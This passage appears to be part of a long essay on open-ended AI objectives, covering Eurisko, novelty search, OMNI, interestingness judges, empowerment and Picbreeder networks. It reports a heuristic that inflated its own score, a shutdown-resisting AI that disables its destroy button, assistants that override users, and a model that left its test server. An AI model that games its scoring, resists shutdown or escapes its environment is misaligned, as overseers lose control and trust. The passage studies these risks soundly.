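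AM's successor, Eurisko, could also create, modify and rate its own heuristics. It scored concepts from 0 to 1000, and its record for a weapon called the energy gun had two scores. One measured how useful the record had been to Eurisko's own reasoning. It fell from 500 to 400 after the program looked for analogies with other weapons and found little. The other, called Worth, measured how useful energy guns were on a ship. It fell from 500 to 100 as simulated ships carrying them kept losing.

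The weapon came from a wargame in which players design fleets under more than a hundred pages of rules. Eurisko's fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982, largely by exploiting loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat claimed about 60% of the credit for the first win. Each morning he had gone through the night's results, removed heuristics he thought were wrong, and rewarded those he understood and liked.

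One of the first heuristics Eurisko created, H59, also exploited a loophole in the program's scoring. Its Worth quickly rose almost to the maximum of 999. Lenat monitored it and found that whenever a new conjecture had a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguards. Lenat eventually moved a small part of the code to a protected level that the rest of the system could not modify.

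Eurisko generated heuristics and favoured those with high scores, so a heuristic that raised its own score, as H59 did, was bound to do well without planning anything. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent has to work out that a delusion box would help it, but H59 shows that selection alone can corrupt a score. Lenat's account is a single paragraph about one program, but the mechanism is simple enough to expect elsewhere. Protecting the code stops a heuristic from rewriting its score, but the heuristic could still earn a high score in a way nobody intended, as the ships with 101 crew members did.

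### Novelty search

Another approach is to stop rating worth and reward only difference. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, describe an evolutionary algorithm that works like this:

1. Run each candidate in the current population and record its behaviour as a point in a space, such as the place where a robot stops.
2. Find the k nearest points, both in the current population and in an archive of behaviours that were novel when they first appeared.
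3. Calculate the candidate's novelty, which is its average distance from those neighbours.
4. Let the most novel candidates reproduce with mutations, update the archive, and repeat.

If μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour of behaviour x, the novelty is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed from i = 1 to k

With k = 3, a robot scores 7 if it stops 6, 7 and 8 squares from its three nearest neighbours, and 0 if it stops in a corner where three others have already stopped.

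Lehman and Stanley argue that the stepping stones to an ambitious goal often look nothing like the goal. Humans descend from flatworms, and pictures bred by users of the website Picbreeder often had ancestors that looked like something else. Rewarding closeness to the goal can therefore lead a search into a dead end. If a two-legged robot earns points for distance, it may learn to fall as far forward as possible. Novelty search also rewards falling, but only until the robot runs out of new ways to fall. After that, it has to stay upright to do anything new.

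In 39 of 40 runs on a maze with misleading dead ends, novelty search evolved a robot that reached the goal. A search that rewarded closeness to the goal succeeded in 3 of 40. Lehman and Stanley then generated 360 random mazes and ran novelty search, the goal-based search and random selection ten times on each. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes and benefited more from extra generations. But all three methods did worse as the shortest route grew longer, and none was reliable on most mazes with routes of more than 80 squares. Novelty search can therefore avoid dead ends, but it is not guaranteed to reach a particular goal.

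The results of novelty search also depend on the programmer, who judges which differences are interesting when choosing how to describe behaviour. Lehman and Stanley recorded only where each robot stopped, so two robots that reached the same corner by different routes counted as identical. A description that recorded how often a robot turned would have favoured robots that spin, and one that included a random number would have made every robot look new. Herrmann and Schmidhuber make a related point about measures that reward rare observations. When a system can't encounter every possibility, what counts as rare depends entirely on how the system groups similar cases.

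The formula does not distinguish useful behaviour from harmful behaviour. Suppose a system designs chemicals and its behaviour space includes toxicity. A compound far more poisonous than any in the archive would have distant neighbours, so it would score highly, and the algorithm would produce variants of it. This tendency is useful for finding faults, and researchers have used novelty search to uncover hidden bugs in software models. It would be dangerous in a system that tested its candidates in the real world.

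Lehman and Stanley's robots have no reason to protect themselves or gather resources, because each runs for 200 steps and is scored only on where it stops. An agent that planned to maximize novelty over many years would have such reasons, because it would need a supply of unfamiliar situations and the means to reach them. It would also gain by deleting the archive of its past behaviors, since they would then count as new again.

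### OMNI and the language model as judge

Choosing tasks by learning progress rules out those an agent cannot learn, but it leaves an endless supply of trivial ones. An agent could keep making progress by arranging cutlery in slightly different ways. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a language model to judge which tasks are interesting.

OMNI estimates progress on each task from the difference between a fast-moving and a slow-moving average of the agent's success rate. It then gives the language model a list of the tasks the agent already does well and prompts it to label the others as interesting or boring. OMNI multiplies the chance of selecting each task labeled boring by 0.001, then rescales all the chances to add up to 1.

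Zhang and colleagues first tested this in Crafter, a 2D version of Minecraft. They mixed 15 interesting tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe, with 90 boring variations, such as collecting a set number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 impossible tasks. If the agent were making equal progress on all 105 achievable tasks, choosing tasks by learning progress alone would give the interesting ones about 14% of the practice. If a judge also sorted the interesting tasks from the boring ones correctly, that share would rise to over 99%.

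The table gives the median number of tasks learned in ten runs. The Crafter row counts only the 15 interesting tasks.

| Environment | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI, instructions in a grid of rooms | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR, a simulated 3D kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, OMNI's agent also learned more tasks (82, against 55 with learning progress alone), even though it rarely practised the boring ones. The judge did almost as well as an oracle given the list of tasks the researchers considered interesting. However, the researchers had created the boring tasks by repeating, combining or rewording the interesting ones, so the experiment shows that a language model can recognize redundancy, which is much easier than recognizing a promising line of research.

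In the kitchen, GPT-4 invented the tasks and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. The learning-progress agent had to choose from randomly generated tasks, most of which were too hard, so OMNI's advantage there may come mainly from proposing feasible tasks. The checks could be loose. For "slice the potato with the knife", the code checked that the potato was visible, then the knife, and then that the potato was sliced, but not that the agent had used the knife. OMNI-EPIC, a 2025 successor that adds environments written in code, also uses a language model to choose what to learn next.

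Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that what helps a person learn may not help a machine, which has a different architecture and different knowledge. They add that a language model has no special insight into what it could learn to compress, and that human intuition may be a poor guide to fields nobody has explored. OMNI partly answers this by measuring the agent's progress directly. But it rarely practises a task that the judge has rejected, so it has little chance of discovering that the judge was wrong. The restriction has some appeal for safety, since a system that pursues only what people recognize as interesting should be easier to follow.

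### What mathematicians find interesting

Mathematics offers a harder test of such judgements, because mathematicians have left records of which results they value. Early programs judged interestingness with fixed formulas. HR (2000), for example, scored concepts for qualities such as novelty, applicability and comprehensibility. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) instead search for a good formula.

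The FERMAT environment starts with a few definitions and applies rules that produce new ones. For example, adding "for some z" to the statement "x times z equals y" gives the concept "x divides y". A short Python program rates how interesting each concept is, and the system uses the ratings to choose which concepts to develop. The EvoAbstract method uses a language model to write and revise these rating programs, and keeps those that help the system rediscover the most entries from a list of 180 textbook concepts and theorems.

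Starting from basic arithmetic, the system rediscovered about 4 textbook entries per 60-second run with random choices and 9 with HR's comprehensibility score, which favours concepts that took few steps to build. With the best programs from EvoAbstract, it rediscovered 24 on average, including powers and prime numbers. But these programs scored equality too highly, which filled the theory with redundant or empty statements. Equality is useful early on, so a program that scores it highly can reach more textbook entries and still choose later steps poorly. Rewarding rediscovery also doesn't test whether a program would give a high score to good mathematics that is not yet in a textbook.

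Gangloff measured agreement with mathematicians more directly, using Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked proofs. Its contributors mark some theorems as main results, list some as important, and name some. Gangloff treated these choices as evidence of interest and tested two ways to predict them. One combined measurable features of a theorem and its proof, and the other used a 32-billion-parameter language model from 2024 to rate the theorem's statement. The table shows how often each method ranked a selected theorem above an unselected one from the same field. Guessing would give 50%.

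| Method | Main results | Listed theorems | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable features | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| Language model | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| Both | 81% | 87% | 84% |

Mathematicians tended to select theorems whose proofs were long compared with their statements, rested on a deep chain of earlier results, and drew on several fields. Knowing how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve the predictions. This is encouraging because an exploring system has to judge a theorem before anyone has used it. When the language model was also given the proofs, it did as well as the features on main results and named theorems, and better on the lists. Gangloff attributes the better result on the lists to the model having learned which results people teach and survey.

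Both methods were much weaker on definitions. The features ranked a main definition above an ordinary one 61% of the time and the language model 55%, compared with 68% for later use. Both also had trouble with close variants. Gangloff had a language model write more general, more specialized, weaker and trivial versions of 1,467 selected theorems, and kept those a prover could prove. The judge picked the original from its group 34% of the time, compared with 21% for random choice. The features did better only when they included how well a statement fitted the preceding text in its file, which people had written to lead up to the original. This weakness matters because an exploring system produces many such variants.

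*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of competition problems with those of 12 language models. It used only 18 problems, and the human raters were 63 online participants, not research mathematicians. Each model's average ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in the human averages. When the human group was randomly split in half, each half's ratings accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, so the best models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

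However, the models' interest ratings were tied too closely to difficulty. A problem's difficulty rating accounted for at least 90% of the variation in its interest rating for the reasoning models, compared with an average of 47% for individual people.

### Gaming the judge

A judge can agree well with people on ordinary examples and still fail when a system searches for whatever the judge rates highly. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 equally interesting projects, and the judge's ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-rated project will appear about 3.2 points better than average, entirely because of rating errors. This happens even if nobody tries to deceive the judge, because choosing the top score favors projects the judge has overrated.

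Training makes this worse because a system can learn what causes the errors. If a judge rates harder problems as more interesting, a system can raise its score by making every problem harder, much as *Absolute Zero*'s proposer did with its convoluted programs. Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interest to show such faults once a system optimizes against it, but they did not test this. A system can exploit the judge when it also writes the judge's input. OMNI's agent in Crafter had no such opportunity, because the judge received only the names of tasks and which ones the agent did well.

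Mishra and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They asked three language models to write interesting problems, removed the invalid ones, and had people rate the rest. The best judge's ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with the human ratings, too weak to rule out chance in such a small sample. Although the problems were not written to exploit them, the judges appear less reliable on machine-written problems, which are what they would have to rate in an open-ended system.

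Combining judges may help, since Mishra and colleagues found that a pool of four models reproduced the spread of human opinion better than any single model. But pooling cancels only the errors the models do not share. Zhang and colleagues propose retraining the judge on fresh human ratings as needed. This would correct many mistakes, but a system can also learn to impress the people who rate it.

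### Which of these systems design?

Of these systems, Eurisko comes closest to passing the four tests. After a simulated battle, it compared the two fleets and proposed several general rules that would each have favoured the winning design. If records of earlier battles did not settle which rule was right, it built fleets that followed one rule and broke another, then made them fight. It developed an account of its fleets while building them, but the account could be wrong. Energy guns failed mainly because ships could carry enough armour to resist them, but Eurisko concluded that a weapon that cannot hit anything at one range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat considered this a good rule that Eurisko had reached by mistake.

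Eurisko also did well at reusing what it learned and learning from its mistakes. In 1981 it learned that the best design choices were nearly extreme, and the next year it applied that rule to find a ship with almost no defences. It once generalized a heuristic by changing an "and" to an "or", which made the heuristic seem relevant far more often without making it more useful. Eurisko deleted the new version and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against making that change again. It was weaker at prediction, since its rules narrowed the choice of fleets but it still needed simulated battles to find out which were good.

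Novelty search fails the account, failure and prediction tests. It records a robot's program and where the robot stopped, but no explanation of how one led to the other. A robot that falls over in a new way counts as a success, so there is no failure to learn from. The algorithm reuses earlier programs by copying and mutating them, without any description of what their parts do.

OMNI gives a mixed result because it uses two models, and only one explains its choices in words. In the kitchen, for example, GPT-4 noted that the agent could find an apple but not pick it up, and concluded that the next tasks should involve simple interactions with familiar objects. This is a reasonable way to choose what to practise, and it responds to the agent's failures. But the agent that learns the tasks is an ordinary neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and GPT-4's explanation doesn't show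 how that network picks up an apple. EvoAbstract does better on reuse because it turns useful parts of its rating programs into named functions that later programs can call. These functions made the programs easier to read, though on two of the three starting theories a version without them eventually scored higher.

Eurisko was relatively clear because Lenat had divided its heuristics into small labelled pieces and rewarded the heuristics he understood, not because of its Worth scores. He divided them because edits to long pieces of code almost always produced nonsense, and the average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3.

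## Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much a system could make happen from its current position, whether or not it ever does, while novelty and interestingness rate what the system has already found. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005, hoping to describe one drive that would help very different creatures survive. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a LessWrong post by Jacob Cannell, quotes their examples. More sugar gives a bacterium time to reach more places, higher status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and more money gives a person more options.

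### Counting what an agent can bring about

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) restates the original definition. An agent takes n actions, A₁ to Aₙ, and then makes an observation, Oₙ. Its empowerment is

𝔈 = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Oₙ)

I stands for mutual information, which here is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the observation. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing the actions, so the formula measures potential influence. An agent that seeks empowerment uses the formula to score situations, then heads for those with high scores. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment*, it does not act in the way that achieves the maximum.

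Many later papers replace the observation with the state of the world. If each action has only one possible outcome in a given state, empowerment is then log₂ of the number of distinct states the agent can reach in n steps. For example, if a robot can reach 4 cells of a building, its empowerment is 2 bits. A key that let it reach 16 cells would raise its empowerment to 4 bits.

| Situation | Reachable states | Empowerment |
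|---|---|---|
| Without the key | 4 | 2 bits |
| With the key | 16 | 4 bits |
| Switched off | 1 | 0 bits |

The last row is an example of a rule in *Efficient Empowerment* (2015): the score is zero when every action leads to the same next state.

Unreliable actions contribute less to empowerment. An agent with two levers, each of which reliably lights its own lamp, has 1 bit of empowerment. If one pull in ten lights the wrong lamp, it has 0.53 bits. Television static adds no empowerment because the agent's actions do not affect it.

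The original version of empowerment measures an agent's influence over its own sensors, which leaves a loophole. Cannell notes that in a text world, a command that echoes whatever the agent types would nearly maximize the score, and that a mirror has a similar effect in a 3D world. Measuring influence over the state of the world largely closes this loophole. But the agent then has to estimate that state from its world model, and if it picks the situations with the highest estimated empowerment, it will tend to pick ones where the model overestimates the agent's control.

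The formula also counts actions that no real agent could work out. For example, some sequence of keystrokes would transfer billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so under the formula anyone with an internet connection already controls that money.

### An agent that empowers itself

A robot that maximized its own empowerment would fetch the key even if it had no use for anything in the other twelve cells, and it would avoid the off switch. An agent that seeks learning progress or information may want survival and equipment as a means to its reward, but this robot's reward is control itself. Theorems on power-seeking concern agents that want control in order to reach some other goal, but this robot would seek control without one.

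Short-sighted planning offers less protection with empowerment than with the other criteria. The empowerment formula already covers the next n steps, so even a robot that plans only its next move will head for a key it could use within n steps.

Cannell writes that in simple simulations, agents driven by empowerment move to the centres of rooms, use keys, block lava and escape from predators. He expects them to seek status and influence in a society, because much of what an agent can achieve there depends on other people. Empowerment can also make agents inactive, as it did in Mantiuk and colleagues' grid world.

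### Empowering people instead

An assistant could maximize a person's empowerment without counting its own. This is closer to Simon's advice to leave successors as many alternatives as possible, and it does not require the assistant to know what the person wants.

*AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du et al., 2020) tested rewarding an assistant for increasing a person's empowerment. Empowerment was too hard to compute exactly, so the paper used a substitute. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes this substitute as the variance of the final states that random actions would reach. In one test, a copilot helped a player land a spacecraft in a game, and its reward combined the game's score with the player's empowerment. According to a passage quoted by a commenter on Cannell's post, when empowerment had too much weight,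 the copilot overrode the player and hovered, since a craft in the air can still go anywhere. Cannell replied that with less weight on empowerment, the copilot steadied the craft and helped players land.

The assistant's behavior also depends on how far ahead it plans. Cannell describes an experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant tried to increase the number of states that another agent, the leader, could reach. The assistant opened a door for the leader, and it moved aside to let the leader walk down a tunnel to a large reward if it planned far enough ahead. With a shorter horizon, it blocked the tunnel because the leader would have had fewer options inside.

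In 2024, Vivek Myers and colleagues made the approach work at a larger scale by training neural networks to estimate how much a person's actions affect later states. They used *effective* empowerment, which is based on the person's actual behaviour rather than the best possible choice of actions, and related it to reward. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) explains that effective empowerment sets a lower limit on average reward if the rewards are spread evenly over all states. This is a strong assumption because people care a great deal about some outcomes and not at all about most.

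*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to programming assistants. These assistants often begin with helpful suggestions but then write functions the programmer did not want. The Empower method trains an assistant to increase the programmer's influence over what happens next, without needing to know the programmer's intention. It uses no human feedback, and the paper presents it as a proof of concept.

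### Would people want to be empowered?

Cannell argues that an AI that aims to empower people does not need to learn their values. People's final goals differ and will change, but plans for almost any distant goal start with gaining health, wealth, knowledge and influence. The further ahead people plan, the more closely the best plan for their own goals resembles the best plan for gaining options. An AI that helped people gain options would therefore serve goals it had never learned, and it could not lock in a mistaken version of them. Cannell would still add learned human values to account for short-term pleasures, such as an expensive meal.

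He also warns that a selfish AI and an altruistic one would both begin by making themselves more capable, so people could not easily tell them apart by what they said or did. He suggests inspecting their internals and testing them in closed simulations.

Several commenters objected that people want to use their options, and using one often means giving up others. A tourist who boards a submarine accepts a loss of control, as does a protester who agrees to be tied to a tree. Cannell answered that the copilot hovered only because it didn't plan far enough ahead. A real spacecraft has limited fuel and will crash if it hovers for too long, so landing preserves more options in the long run. This answer works for the spacecraft only because landing happens to preserve options, so it would not help someone who wanted to give away a fortune.

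The sharpest disagreement was about a person who decides to die after centuries of good life. Cannell accepted that an AI devoted solely to that person's empowerment would never want them to give up. He argued that an ideally aligned AI would also prevent suicide, because a suicidal person would usually prefer that their suffering be removed. Another commenter replied that several countries allow euthanasia and that it is sometimes the moral choice.

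Another objection was that an AI whose only goal was to make people powerful might persuade or alter them to want power for its own sake, and their original values would then no longer matter. Cannell replied that the AI would have no reason to change anyone's goals. He is right about the original formula, which is calculated from the best possible use of a person's actions, regardless of what the person wants. But effective empowerment depends on how the person behaves, so an assistant that maximizes it does have a reason to change that behaviour.

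One commenter objected to the formula itself, using the example of an AI that makes a person sit at a box that encrypts everything they do and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person's empowerment would be immense because every action leads to a different future, but they couldn't aim for a future they would like.

### Nine bits and nothing to choose

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that a much simpler device can have the same effect. In the paper's example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and a robot decides which of two sets of controls will work.

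- *Switches.* A board of seven switches responds, but all four goals are blocked. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which makes 8 choices. Over three steps there are 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits.
- *Goals.* The switches are dead, but the person can reach any one of the four goals at the first, second or third step, or reach none. That makes 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits.

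A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment chooses the switches and leaves the person unable to attain anything. This version of the formula counts whole histories, but counting only the final states also favours the switches, by 6 bits to 2.3. Adding more switches widens the gap without limit. The example is artificial, but in ordinary life, too, most of what people could influence is irrelevant to their goals, since they care whether a room is clean and not where each speck of dust lies.

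Another problem with effective empowerment is that a person who pursues a single goal by a fixed plan scores zero, because they always act the same way in the same situation and their actions therefore provide no information about what follows. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues remark that pursuing a goal and maximizing this kind of information are opposite activities, because only the second requires randomness.

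### Bystanders

Helping one person can also leave others with less control. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measure this loss by comparing a trained assistant with a reference assistant in the same environment. If J is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over an episode with later steps discounted, then

disempowerment = J(with the reference assistant) − J(with the trained assistant)

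The bystander is disempowered if the result is positive. The reference assistant in the experiments acted at random.

The environments were 5×5 grids in which a user and a bystander walked to goals that kept moving, while an assistant moved the boxes in their way. Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. They trained each kind once to maximize the user's empowerment and once to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

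| What the assistant could do | Maximizing empowerment | Inferring the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The figures for assistants that maximized empowerment therefore ranged from 27% to 56%, while the highest figure, 96%, was for goal inference. The two objectives differed significantly only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment-maximizing assistant had less reason to interfere because its calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander moved at random.

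None of these assistants had any reason to harm the bystander. One that could not pull boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on that goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user's goal never appeared there.

Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 new layouts, in which people had to collect a key before they could enter their goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. Maximizing the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer. The sum weights both people equally, which is only one possible choice. An assistant in a crowd would also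 need to know what every bystander was able to do.

### Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power

Jobst Heitzig, one of the three authors of the switchboard proof, has developed an alternative with Ram Potham. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count the goals that people can attain. For each goal g that a person might conceivably have, the AI estimates C(g), the probability that the person would attain it if they tried, reduced for any delay. The estimate comes from a model of how people behave, including their mistakes. The person's power, in bits, is

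I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where ζ is greater than 1 and normally 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes, has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. On the switchboard every C(g) is zero, so a robot guided by this measure would choose the controls that reach the goals. The encryption box does badly for the same reason.

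The next formula combines the power of everyone affected:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each have a combined power of 0. If one of them falls to 0 bits, the combined power becomes negative, no matter how much the other gains. This keeps an assistant from helping its user by taking away a bystander's last choice. Other formulas combine power over time and uncertain outcomes.

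The AI maximizes the result softly, choosing each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term power it expects from that action. With β = 5, one extra bit multiplies the odds of choosing an action by 32. Heitzig and Potham want this softness because errors in the model or the measure will make some actions falsely seem empowering. But it is a weak safeguard against large errors, since a mistake that adds 10 bits to an action's score multiplies the odds of choosing it by about 10¹⁵.

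Because the measure allows for human error, more options are not always better. Suppose a person is e³ (about 20) times as likely to pick the option they want as any given alternative. The best menu for that person has about 19 items and gives 2.4 bits of power. A menu of 1,000 items has an empowerment of almost 10 bits, but by this measure it gives −1.4 bits, which is less than having no choice. The AI also has a reason to check orders. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time and can wait, it asks for one confirmation and then obeys.

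An AI that values its survival only as a means to human power may still resist being shut down. In Heitzig and Potham's simple model of such an AI with a pause button and a destroy button, for most settings it leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. If people rely on it enough, it may disable the pause button too. This is worrying because the people who want to destroy it may be right that its estimate of human power is wrong.

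Heitzig and Potham also expect that the AI might mislead people about each other's intentions when false beliefs would help them cooperate. It could also gain more power than the people it serves, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. They warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model of human behaviour, and they call for independent attempts to break the approach. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot could game the list of possible goals. They do not claim that this or any other measure they study is a safe objective by itself.

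The experimental evidence is limited so far. In the 2025 version of the work, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small grid world where a locked door blocked a person from reaching their goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing what the goal was. The experiment included only one person, so it did not test how the measure balances one person's power against another's.

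### Estimating the empowerment of language-model agents

Empowerment can also be used to measure an agent that pursues something else. In September 2025, Song and colleagues first released EELMA, a method for doing this with agents that read and write text. Counting states does not work for such agents because the same state can be described in many ways.

EELMA converts each piece of text in an agent's records into a list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same situation get similar numbers. It then trains neural networks to pick out the later observation that followed a given moment from among observations in unrelated records. The networks do this once using only the current observation and once using the agent's action as well. If the action makes the right answer easier to recognize, it probably influenced what happened, and the size of the improvement gives the estimate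 of empowerment in bits.

In a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where empowerment can be calculated exactly, the empowerment estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. Song and colleagues also tested four language models on simulated websites. Estimated empowerment rose with success on three of the four kinds of site, but not on shopping sites, where they suspect the main difficulty was reasoning about prices. Across all the sites, the correlation was only 0.39. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and o3, are far behind those of late 2026.

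One experiment tested whether estimated empowerment could identify moments when an agent gains access. The agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in as a shop's administrator, which GPT-4o did in 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits for typing valid login details and −0.09 for typing invalid ones. True empowerment is never negative, but the estimate can be. The method used no information about the importance of logging in, so it might help flag an agent that is acquiring privileges in ways its developers did not foresee.

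High scores can also be misleading. The model Qwen scored well on a copy of Reddit while failing at its tasks, because in 40% of its attempts it had left the test server for real websites. This makes the score a poor measure of skill, but a safety monitor should catch an agent that has escaped its test environment. The false alarms in a customer-service test were less useful. The smaller models invented invalid commands, and the varied error messages they got back looked like influence.

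### Do more options mean better explanations?

Of the four tests for telling design from search, an agent that maximizes its own empowerment does best on reuse. A key that opens twelve cells is worth more to it than a key that opens one, so it has a reason to prefer general-purpose tools. It fails the account test because its score depends on which doors open, not on how a lock works, so it doesn't need a description of its tools. It can pass the failure test if a jammed lock makes it revise its beliefs about the key, but that revision comes from its world model rather than from the empowerment objective. Like MAGELLAN, it can predict success, such as getting through a door, without being able to explain it.

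Explanations have some value for an AI that aims to increase people's power. Someone using a machine with four buttons, each of which produces a different result, has 2 bits of empowerment whether or not the buttons have labels, because empowerment is calculated for the best possible use of them. By Heitzig and Potham's measure of power, a user who can read the labels attains any of the four results for certain and has 2 bits, while one who has to guess succeeds a quarter of the time and has log₂(4 × 0.25²) = −2 bits. They therefore expect their AI to label its buttons and commit to responding in predictable ways.

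A label is a story in Flint's sense, but it covers only what a button does, and the machine behind it can stay opaque. The measure would favour intelligible parts if the list of possible goals included repairing or modifying the machine, because a person who understood it could then attain more goals. This inference from the formula has a gap, because an AI that carried out every repair on request would raise the person's power just as much without anyone having to understand the machine.

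## Whether these criteria produce understandable results

None of the self-directed criteria requires a system to make things that people can understand. Understandable parts might still appear as a side effect, but *Search versus design* predicts that the results will be unwieldy by default. The best evidence against this prediction comes from small neural networks that people bred on a website by choosing pictures they found interesting.

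### Skulls, butterflies and apples

The website Picbreeder ran from 2008 until about 2016. It showed a visitor 15 images, each drawn by a separate neural network. The visitor picked one or more, and the site mutated the networks behind them to make the next 15. Visitors could also publish an image for others to continue from. Nobody set an overall goal, so a visitor whose image of an egg began to look like a teapot could switch to breeding teapots.

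Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel draws the whole image. The same procedure can draw the pattern that any single neuron computes, so these networks are unusually easy to inspect.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, took three of the bred networks and trained other networks to draw the same images:

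1. They rearranged each bred network into regular layers without changing what it calculates.
2. They kept this layout but replaced the weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, with random ones.
3. They trained the new network by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to match the bred network's image.
4. They drew the pattern of every neuron in both networks, then changed weights one at a time and watched what happened to the image.

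The two skulls look the same, but the networks that produce them have different internal representations. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, none of the 12 layers before the output represents the skull as symmetric. The neurons in these layers show fine, irregular patterns that combine into a skull only at the end.

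Changing single weights revealed the same difference:

| Image | Bred network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Skull | One weight opens the mouth and another makes an eye wink | Every weight distorts the skull in a meaningless way |
| Butterfly | The wings change together and stay symmetric | The symmetry often breaks |
| Apple | One weight swings the stem around the top of the apple | A weight that changes the apple's size also changes its stem |

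Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several unconnected places, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. They compare this to spaghetti code, and its opposite, which they call a unified factored representation, to clean, modular software.

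A function with one input shows what fracture does. Both of these formulas calculate |x| when k, a and b are all 1:

f(x) = k · [max(0, x) + max(0, −x)]

g(x) = a · max(0, x) + b · max(0, −x)

The two formulas originally give the same outputs, so no test of those outputs could tell them apart. Suppose someone then adjusts k in the first formula and a and b in the second, keeping all three positive, until the answer for x = 2 falls from 2 to 0.5. In the first formula, k becomes 0.25, so the answer for −2 also falls to 0.5. In the second, only a changes, so the answer for −2 stays at 2 and the symmetry is lost.

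Kumar and colleagues considered whether the network trained to draw the skull might be organized in a way that looking at individual neurons would miss. They recombined the neurons' patterns to find the main directions of variation, but this made the network look only slightly tidier. When they changed many weights at once in random directions, the bred skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained one still lost its shape. Networks built from a more standard type of neuron were also disorganized.

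Kumar and colleagues chose the weight changes they illustrate to show both kinds of network at their best, but they published the full set. Three images is a small sample, though they cite a 2018 study by Joost Huizinga and others that found such separable features to be common in Picbreeder's networks.

### Tidy networks without an account

Picbreeder is a search by Flint's definition, because it generates many candidates and keeps the ones people prefer. Its visitors chose between images and didn't need to look at the networks, so the orderly networks are a counterexample to his claim that unwieldiness is the default, at least for networks this small.

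The bred networks still fall some way short of designed ones. Of the four tests, they do best on reuse, because the network encodes symmetry once and applies it to everything built on top. They fail the account test, because breeding a skull does not produce a description of how the skull works. Researchers found the weight that opens the mouth by changing weights and looking at the results. Kumar and colleagues also did not measure whether people could predict anything from the tidier network. They were mainly interested in whether a network can learn and create new things, and treated clear organization as a means to that.

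One practical benefit of good organization now has experimental support. Neural networks tend to lose old abilities when they learn new ones, and Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether good organization reduces this loss. Both researchers devised novelty search and worked on the 2025 study, so this is not an independent replication. They retrained each network on one part of an image, for example until the skull's mouth opened, then retrained it back to the original. They repeated this cycle 30 times and measured how much it damaged the rest of the image.

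The bred networks forgot less on all four changes that suited their structure. But every network forgot a lot when the change was a large X painted on one side of the skull. The advantage therefore depends on whether the new task fits the regularities the network already encodes.

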